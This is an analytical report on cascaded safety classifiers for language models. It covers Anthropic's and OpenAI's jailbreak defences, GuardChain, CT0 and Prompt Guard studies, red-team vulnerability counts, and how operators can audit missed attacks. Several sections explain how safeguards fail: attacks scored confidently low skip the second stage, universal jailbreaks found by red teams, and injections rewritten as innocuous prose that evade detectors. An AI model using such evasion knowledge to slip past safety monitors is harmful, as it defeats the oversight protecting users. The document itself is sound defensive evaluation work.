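### Where the savings came from

The two-model cascade uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of the saving comes from using a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues say that the updated larger classifier alone reduced compute threefold, because it uses a newer model and runs more efficiently. That would lower compute from 150 units to 50 without a first stage. Adding the first stage then reduced it to 27.8 units, a factor of 1.8.

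Their other figures suggest that the cascade saves slightly more. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10% of traffic, the total should be 43% of the second stage's compute, a 2.3-fold saving. For the cascade to use 27.8 units, the larger classifier would have to use 64 rather than 50. The figure of 64 also fits the final system better, since 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, the published figure, while 5.5% of 50 is 2.8. With either figure, the cascade itself roughly halved the compute.

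Replacing the small classifier with a probe reduced compute more than escalating less traffic did. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the two-model cascade's compute, so a first stage that used almost none would reduce the total from 27.8 to 6.4 units, a factor of 4.3. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% would reduce it further to 3.5 units, a factor of 1.8. Together, these changes account for the eightfold difference between the two cascades.

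Cunningham and colleagues also report an experiment in which a probe cascade let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, using a hundredth of the compute. A reduction that large requires escalating only about 1% of exchanges. The production system escalates 5.5%, so it uses about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on every exchange.

### From WildChat to production traffic

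With a budget of 0.1% on WildChat, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic and the exchange classifier 0.038%. These rates may be below the budget because WildChat's users ask more borderline questions than Anthropic's customers do. By contrast, thresholds from the curated Dolly prompts usually produced more false alarms on real users' prompts than planned.

The budget applied to each classifier, not to the cascade as a whole. In the two-model cascade, the larger classifier on its own would have flagged 0.1% of WildChat, and requiring the smaller one to flag the same text could only lower that rate.

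Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% figure as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is at most 0.05%. The researchers measured the 0.05% rate in a trial on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in which the system scored live exchanges without acting on them.

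The refusal rate also limits recall. In the example traffic, a system that refuses 0.05% of prompts blocks 500 a day, so it can't catch more than half of the 1,000 harmful ones. Requests for help with weapons probably make up a much smaller share of Anthropic's traffic, which would leave room for high recall.

The final system also refused more traffic than the two-model cascade, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. The probe may be responsible, because it flags more scientific requests and its score counts for more than half of the final score. But the two cascades protected different models, and the types of request may have differed too, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the design. The figures support a large saving in compute at a similar refusal rate, but not a reduction in false alarms.

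### What the vulnerability counts permit

The vulnerability rates come from very few successful attacks. If attackers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate per query, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution:

probability of k finds = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where λ is the expected number. One find is compatible with a λ as high as 5.57, since the chance of finding one or none would then still be 2.5%. It is also compatible with a λ as low as 0.025, where the chance of finding at least one is 2.5%. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives a 95% interval for the rate.

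| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-model cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Probe cascade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

All four intervals overlap. The final system has the lowest measured rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but its true rate could be higher than that of any of the others. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the two-model cascade, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about half of the time. For the separate classifiers, the same calculation gives about 15%. Even if the separate classifiers' measured rate were exact, ruling out that the final system is equally vulnerable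 would have taken about 300,000 queries with only one vulnerability found.

There is stronger evidence that judging prompts and replies together helps. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in favour of the three would occur about 4% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the grouping was chosen after the counts were known.

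The intervals understate the uncertainty because finds aren't independent. An attacker who finds one vulnerability may find a related one soon afterwards. Anthropic also changed the rules for the two cascades, raising the top prize to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made each query more likely to find a vulnerability, which would make the cascades look worse than they are. But the final system protected a newer model, and if that model refused more attacks by itself, the cascade would look better than it is.

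Search times don't resolve the question either. The single vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if both systems are equally hard to break. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and one find in that time is compatible with a true average of one every 310 hours.

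### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a different kind of cascade. A fast classifier decides whether content concerns biology. If so, a reasoning model assigns the content to a category in a list of biological threats, and the service withholds it if that category is forbidden. The cascade checks users' messages, the results of external tools and the model's final reply. OpenAI first used it for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, and the test results for GPT-5 come from that launch.

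In February 2026, OpenAI described a cybersecurity version of its cascade for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The topic classifier's threshold had to give at least 90% recall on content resembling production traffic. The table shows the results for both versions.

| Version | Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, GPT-5 | Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology, GPT-5 | Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% |
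| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex | Topic classifier | Above 90% | Not given |
| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex | Reasoning monitor, prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex | Reasoning monitor, replies | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The two stages' figures measure different things. The topic classifier counts anything about the subject as a positive, including a student's homework. The cybersecurity monitor counts harmful actions, such as stealing passwords, and "high-risk dual use", such as complex work on exploiting software flaws. A security professional may have a good reason for a dual-use request, so some of the requests the monitor correctly flags come from legitimate users.

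OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content. For every 100 prompts that the cybersecurity monitor should flag, it catches about 78 and wrongly flags another 132. For every 100 replies it should flag, it catches about 89 and wrongly flags another 280.

The monitors' precision in deployment could be higher or lower than in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples, including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. Ordinary traffic contains easier cases, which should raise precision, but probably also a much smaller share of harmful ones, which lowers it. Outsiders can't calculate precision on ordinary traffic without knowing the false-positive rate there.

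The difficult examples also affect recall. In a public contest to jailbreak GPT-5, attackers submitted 277 good reports, which OpenAI sorted into six groups. It checked ten examples from each group and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two weren't really harmful. Recall was therefore 100% on 58 attacks, compared with 83.8% on the difficult set. But because the 58 attacks were of only six kinds, they provide much less information than 58 unrelated attacks would.

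Attackers had more success against the cybersecurity monitor. In 1,375 hours, they found six universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones, which worked on at least four of six test prompts. The tests used earlier models with the monitor switched on. Attackers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours of testing Anthropic's system, but the results are hard to compare because the companies tested different subjects and graded success differently. Anthropic required a jailbroken answer to contain half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, while OpenAI looked for content that broke its rules.

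When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Other outside testers also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI says the final version blocked all the serious ones it had verified.

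The effect of the monitor's low precision depends on what OpenAI does with a flag. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used flags to send some traffic to a less capable model and to decide which accounts to investigate. A false alarm does little harm to a user if it only adds to the account's record and OpenAI waits for repeated flags before acting. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI stopped switching users to a less capable model and began blocking individual messages for some customers, who now lose an answer when there is a false alarm.

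### Screening by topic or for jailbreaks

A topic classifier has an easier task than a jailbreak classifier because it doesn't have to judge intent. It should send a student's and an attacker's questions about the same pathogen to the monitor, even if the attacker uses an unfamiliar jailbreak, provided the topic remains recognisable. A probe like Anthropic's has to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones on the same topic, so new ways of disguising a harmful request are more likely to get past it.

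The share of traffic that a topic classifier escalates depends on how common the topic is. Suppose 2% of the example traffic, or 20,000 prompts a day, concerns biology. A classifier with a recall of 96% and a precision of 73.7% would escalate 19,200 of those prompts and about 6,900 others, or 2.6% of all traffic. That is less than half the rate of Anthropic's probe. But if a fifth of a coding service's traffic concerned security, a topic classifier with a recall of 90% would escalate at least 18% of the traffic, almost all of it harmless.

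Screening by topic also does little to reduce false alarms. Most of the benign prompts that a biology monitor wrongly flags are about biology, so the topic classifier passes them to the monitor, and the cascade has roughly the same precision as the monitor alone. A first stage that detects harm can clear some of these prompts before they reach the second stage, provided the two stages make different mistakes. Its score can also contribute to the final decision, as in Anthropic's weighted average. Averaging in a topic score would make less sense, because a prompt that is more clearly about biology isn't necessarily more harmful.

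An operator protecting against a few rare subjects could therefore get high recall with little compute by using a topic classifier as the first stage, as long as the second stage is precise enough by itself. For a subject that makes up much of the service's normal business, a first stage that detects harm is probably better. The companies' results don't show which approach stops more attacks, because neither company tested both on the same traffic.

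According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, OpenAI combined the two approaches in two of its GPT-5.6 models by keeping the topic classifier and reasoning monitor and adding classifiers that read the model's activations. If the activation classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. A false alarm then only delays the reply briefly, unless the second check makes the same mistake.

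## How a cascade misses attacks, and how to find out

A cascade fails most seriously when its first stage gives an attack a low score, because the attack then never reaches the second stage.

With an escalation band from 0.35 to 0.65, the second stage sees only inputs that the first stage scores in that range. It can catch an attack scored 0.5 but not one scored 0.05, although 0.05 is the worse mistake. A band therefore works only if most of the first stage's mistakes get intermediate scores, which is least likely for attacks unlike those in the first stage's training data.

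### GuardChain on unfamiliar attacks

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage chain called GuardChain. Pattern rules first look for phrases typical of attacks. A set of decision trees running on an ordinary processor (CPU) then scores the remaining prompts by their words and character sequences. The chain blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and sends the rest to Mamba-130M, a language model with 130 million parameters that runs on a graphics processor (GPU).

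The researchers collected prompts from nine public sources. In one test, they trained the CPU classifier on four sources and tested it on the other five, which supplied 3,196 attacks and 100 benign prompts.

| System | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and CPU classifier | 27.8% | 3% | 0.435 |
| Full chain | 40.2% | 7% | 0.573 |
| Mamba alone | 97.5% | 42% | 0.981 |
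| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.985 |

F1 is nearly useless here because 97% of the test prompts are attacks. Mamba scored 0.981 even though it wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 benign prompts, and flagging every prompt would score higher. Recall is more informative. The full chain missed 1,910 attacks, most of which Mamba would have caught.

Majhi and colleagues say that the CPU classifier confidently passed 72% of the attacks. That figure is somewhat too high because it counts all 2,307 attacks that the rules and the CPU classifier missed, including 397 that Mamba then caught. Those 397 must have been inside the escalation band, so at most 1,910 attacks (60%) skipped Mamba. Mamba alone missed only about 80 attacks, so at least 1,830 (57%) must have skipped it.

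The CPU classifier relies on wording, and it gives almost no weight to words that weren't in its training data. The training sources are mostly elaborate jailbreak prompts, while some of the held-out sources, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, mostly contain harmful requests in plain language. The classifier will probably give these plain requests low scores because they contain none of the jailbreak phrases it learned.

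### How far a wider band helps

With a margin of 0.05 on each side of 0.5, the chain had an F1 of 0.478 on the unfamiliar sources. Widening the margin to 0.15 raised F1 to 0.573 and recall from about 31% to 40%. The wider band sent 20% of the prompts to Mamba, but most of the attacks still scored too low to be sent.

Majhi and colleagues tried much wider margins on prompts disguised with misspellings, digits in place of letters and invisible characters:

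| Margin | Prompts sent to Mamba | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 0.35 |
| 0.15 | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 0.51 |
| 0.35 | 34.4% | 0.65 |

Even the widest band had a lower F1 than flagging every prompt, which would score 0.70 on this set. In the paper's main results, the CPU classifier had an F1 of 0.948 on the same prompts, so the version in this experiment had presumably not been trained on disguised text.

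A symmetric band is also a wasteful way to look for missed attacks. Raising its upper end sends Mamba more prompts that the service would otherwise block, which can only reduce false alarms. To catch more attacks, an operator should lower the bottom of the band and keep the top unchanged.

Majhi and colleagues also trained a router on undisguised prompts to choose which inputs to escalate, but it did no better. It escalated only 0.4% of the disguised prompts, and F1 was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the CPU classifier alone. They suggest widening the band when a prompt contains many unfamiliar character sequences. That could catch some confident mistakes, but it would also escalate harmless prompts in rare languages or with unusual formatting.

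### Why GuardChain did worse on familiar attacks

When the test prompts came from the same sources as the training data, the CPU classifier alone had an F1 of 0.968. Putting the pattern rules in front of it lowered F1 to 0.909. Adding Mamba, which received 1.9% of the prompts, raised F1 only to 0.911.

Majhi and colleagues don't give the rules' error counts, but they can be estimated from the other figures. On 5,924 test prompts, the CPU classifier alone missed 131 attacks and raised 68 false alarms. The rules settled 1,051 prompts before the classifier saw them. If the rules can only block prompts, they can't add any misses, so the cascade's F1 of 0.909 implies about 480 to 630 false alarms. The false-positive rate would have risen from 2.5% to between 17% and 23%.

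Two other results also suggest that the rules are the main cause of the loss. On the disguised prompts, where the rules settled only about 4% of cases, adding them lowered F1 by 0.006. On the unfamiliar sources, the rules caught one attack out of 3,196. The thresholds may account for a smaller part of the loss, because the chain centres its band on 0.5 while the CPU classifier's best threshold on familiar data was about 0.33.

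A first stage that blocks prompts by itself can cause false alarms that no later stage can correct. The operator could have the rules escalate matching prompts instead, or remove the rules that match many benign prompts.

### CT0 on WildJailbreak

*CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) also tested the small security model's fast mode, slow mode and cascade on WildJailbreak's full evaluation set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts.

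| Mode | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast mode, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Slow mode | 96.6% | 14.3% |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% |

On the full set, the slow mode alone caught 43 more attacks than the cascade, with only one fewer false alarm (30 compared with 31). It also beat the cascade on both measures on the smaller subset of 510 prompts.

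The cascade again applied a threshold of 0.2 to scores outside its band of 0.3 to 0.7. At that threshold, the fast mode alone would have flagged every prompt in the band, so the slow mode could only remove flags. The slow mode ran on about 750 prompts, cleared three benign ones, and let through 22 attacks that the fast mode would have caught.

Of the 112 attacks the cascade missed, 90 scored below 0.2, so the slow mode never examined them. Even a perfect slow mode would therefore have raised recall only to 95.5%.

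### How confident the misses are

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, proposes a measure of how low the scores of missed attacks are. If M is the set of attacks that score below the threshold and pᵢ is the score of attack i, the severity S is

S = (1 / |M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the attacks in M. An S near 1 means that the missed attacks scored close to zero.

Biswas tested Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models and a detector from ProtectAI, mostly on prompt injections. He set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on one public dataset and used the same threshold on the others. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but S was at least 0.99 whenever there were enough misses to measure it.

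The high S values mostly reflect the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, so S could not have been lower than 0.97. The result does show that an escalation band around 0.5 would have been useless for these detectors, because it would have contained none of the missed attacks.

A low calibration error doesn't rule out confident misses either. On documents with harmful injected text, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a calibration error of only 0.062, even though it gave the attacks an average score of 0.09. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so a detector that gave every document a score of zero would have had a calibration error of 0.072. On the example traffic, its error would be 0.001. Despite these low scores, the Prompt Guard model caught 78% of the attacks because its threshold was 0.004, but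 it also flagged 14.5% of the benign documents.

Biswas ran the injections on two open language models, and about two in five worked. The larger Prompt Guard model and the ProtectAI detector missed injections that worked about as often as the ones they caught. The three dedicated detectors did better on jailbreak prompts than on most injections, missing between 1% and 14% of the jailbreak prompts.

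For a cascade, it is more useful to know how missed attacks rank against benign traffic. If 1% of benign prompts score higher than a missed attack, the operator can send that attack to the second stage by escalating about 1% of traffic. If 60% score higher, the operator would have to escalate about 60% of traffic, which is impractical.

CT0's fast mode is an example of the first situation. In a test with 165 prompt injections and 70 benign texts, its AUROC was 0.998, but it caught only 21 attacks at a threshold of 0.5. It caught 88 at 0.2, with no false alarms at either threshold. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that another fast guard had an AUROC of 0.996 but missed about 30% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5. In both cases, a lower threshold would catch many of the missed attacks with few extra escalations.

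ProtectAI's detector has the second problem. On injections that change a model's task without adding harmful text, its AUROC was 0.42, so benign documents scored higher than attacks more often than not. Lowering the threshold would mostly escalate harmless documents, so the operator would need a different first stage.

### Auditing the prompts that the first stage allows

Labelled attacks show how the first stage handles known methods. To look for attacks that use other methods, the operator can take a random sample of the prompts that the first stage allowed, run the second stage on them, and have people read whatever it flags. This check can run after the service has replied, so users don't have to wait.

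Suppose the first stage allows N prompts a day, the operator samples n of them, and people confirm k attacks among the flags. The estimated number of attacks that the first stage misses each day is

missed attacks ≈ k × N / (n × R₂′)

where R₂′ is the second stage's recall on attacks that the first stage misses.

With a base rate of 0.1%, the sample has to be large. Detector A at a threshold of 0.2 allows 899,120 prompts a day, of which 20 are harmful, or about one in 45,000. The table shows what an audit with detector B would find on average, assuming that B's recall of 95% and false-positive rate of 0.1% also hold for the prompts A allows. It compares a normal day, with 20 misses, with a day when a new attack method raises the number to 200.

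| Prompts sampled | Attacks found if A misses 20 a day | Attacks found if A misses 200 a day | False alarms to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 45,000 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 45 |
| 450,000 | 9.5 | 95 | 450 |

A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no attacks, whether A misses 20 a day or 200. With a sample of 45,000, the operator could investigate whenever the audit finds four or more attacks. That would happen about 2% of the time at 20 misses a day and about 98% of the time at 200.

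Running B on 45,000 prompts takes 4.5 million units of compute, about 40% of what the cascade uses in a day. Spreading the audit over 30 days, at 1,500 prompts a day, adds only 1.4% to the cascade's daily compute, but the audit then finds missed attacks slowly. If misses rose to 200 a day, auditing 1,500 prompts a day would take almost two weeks on average to find four attacks.

Small counts give only rough estimates. If the audit finds one attack in 45,000 prompts, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 117 a day. Even so, A's recall is probably at least 89%. To show with 95% confidence that A misses fewer than 100 attacks a day, the operator needs to audit only about 28,400 prompts, provided that none of them is an attack. Estimating the number of misses to within about 50% would take around 730,000 prompts.

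The operator can use a smaller sample by drawing more of it from scores just below the threshold, where missed attacks are probably more common. Each confirmed attack then counts as 1 / (q × R₂′) attacks, where q is the probability that the audit would sample that prompt. Some of the sample still has to come from the lowest scores, where the confident mistakes are. A single attack found there can change the estimate a lot. If the audit samples one in 1,000 of those prompts, each attack it confirms there counts as about 1,050.

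The audit can't find attacks that both detectors miss. If A and B have the same weakness, B's recall on A's misses could be far below 95%, and the audit would make the cascade look safer than it is. The operator can check this by running B on labelled attacks that A misses. Using a detector from a different family for part of the audit would help too. B can also run at its looser setting, since a false alarm in an audit takes a reviewer's time but doesn't affect a user.

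### Counting errors by stage

For every missed attack in a labelled test, the operator should record whether the first stage allowed it or the second stage cleared it, because a single recall figure doesn't show which stage to fix.

| Cascade | Attacks | Allowed by the first stage | Cleared by the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A at 0.2, then the original B | 1,000 | 20 | 49 |
| CT0 on WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 90 | 22 |

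The second stage causes most of the misses in the example cascade, so loosening B would help most. In CT0's cascade, however, most of the missed attacks never reached the slow mode. Changing the slow mode's instructions could recover at most 22 of the missed attacks, so the operator should first send it lower-scoring prompts.

False alarms need the same breakdown, which in GuardChain would have shown directly how many benign prompts the rules blocked. Recording how many prompts each stage handled also helps, because the error rate for the whole chain can be low even when one stage handles few prompts and gets most of them wrong.

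### Comparing the cascade with each stage alone

A cascade is only worth building if it does better than one of its stages alone, or does about as well and costs less to run. A fair comparison gives each system the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, a system can appear to detect more attacks just because its threshold is looser.

In CT0's results, the cascade's false-positive rate of 14.8% lies between the fast mode's rates at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3. If the fast mode used 0.2 for about 85% of prompts, chosen at random, and 0.3 for the rest, it would have the same false-positive rate and a recall of 94.5%, compared with the cascade's 94.4%. The cascade therefore did no better than the fast mode alone, even though it ran the slow mode on a third of the prompts. In practice, a fixed threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 would probably do about as well as the random mix and would be safer against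 repeated attempts.

GuardChain's results on unfamiliar sources are harder to compare because the false-positive rates differ. Mamba alone caught 97.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 42%, while the chain caught 40% with a rate of 7%. Flagging additional prompts at random until the chain's false-positive rate reached 42% would raise its recall only to about 63%, so Mamba is clearly better at that rate. Majhi and colleagues don't report the scores needed to tell whether it is also better at 7%. Even 7% would be far too high for most services, and 100 benign prompts are too few to measure the lower rates that an operator would normally want.

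### Testing on new attack sources

A random split puts prompts from the same source in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can do well by recognising the source's style. To test for this, the operator can leave one source out of training, measure recall on it, and repeat for each source. The operator also has to set the thresholds using only the other sources.

Majhi and colleagues' results show how much difference this can make:

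| Classifier | Recall with a random split | Recall on held-out sources |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| GuardChain's CPU classifier | 95.9% | 26.0% |
| Random forest | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Mamba-130M | 95.6% | 97.5% |

With a random split, the six classifiers are almost equally good. On held-out sources, every classifier except Mamba loses at least 30 percentage points.

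Mamba's result may not be a fair test of unfamiliar attacks. The researchers used one trained copy of Mamba for all their tests and don't show that its training data excluded the five held-out sources. When they trained Gemma on a random sample from all nine sources, its F1 on the same five rose from 0.795 to 0.997. Mamba's high recall could also come from training on those sources. Mamba also flagged benign prompts about ten times as often as in the random split, so part of its recall may come from flagging more prompts overall.

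A held-out test also needs varied benign prompts. All 100 in this one came from a single source, so the false-positive rates might be quite different on other harmless traffic.

An operator should also test attacks that people or programs have adapted to evade the first stage. If a low first-stage score is enough to let an input through, an attacker doesn't have to fool the second stage. Biswas used a language model to rewrite injections as innocuous prose, which raised the detectors' miss rates to nearly 100%, and some of the rewritten attacks still worked.

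### When to use one detector

Mayoral-Vilches compared fast, slow and combined modes on several security tasks. The figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Task | Fast mode | Slow mode | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts about vulnerabilities | 43.4 | 38.0 | 48.3 |
| Reviewing code for vulnerabilities | 84.1 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| Judging whether an agent's actions are risky | 73.7 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
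| Judging findings from security tests | 83.3 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Detecting refusals | 96.5 | 76.7 | 82.3 |

The cascade did best on the first two tasks, where the modes were similarly accurate and made different mistakes. When one mode was much better, combining them gave a result between the two. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, particularly for code review and risky actions, but the losses on the last two tasks are large. If the cheap detector is more accurate, it is better to use it alone. If the expensive one is much more accurate, the operator has to decide whether the cascade's savings are worth the additional errors.

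A cheap detector can also be good enough for familiar attacks. On these, the linear classifier in Majhi and colleagues' tests had an F1 of 0.964 and took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt, while GuardChain had an F1 of 0.911 and took 33 milliseconds. The researchers estimate that the linear classifier would cost $0.17 per million prompts, less than a tenth of GuardChain's cost. Neither is a good choice for stopping new attacks, since recall on unfamiliar sources was 27% for the linear classifier and 40% for GuardChain.

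Running the second-stage detector on every prompt is better than using a cascade if the service has enough compute, unless that detector raises too many false alarms. GuardChain's two classifiers are much closer in running cost than detectors A and B are. Running Mamba on every prompt would cost about $6.80 per million, versus $3.58 for the chain on unfamiliar prompts, and Mamba alone was faster because the CPU classifier took twice as long per prompt. Low traffic also makes it easier to do without a cascade. A service with 10,000 prompts a day could run detector B on all of them for 1 million units of compute, less than a tenth of what the example cascade uses for its million prompts.
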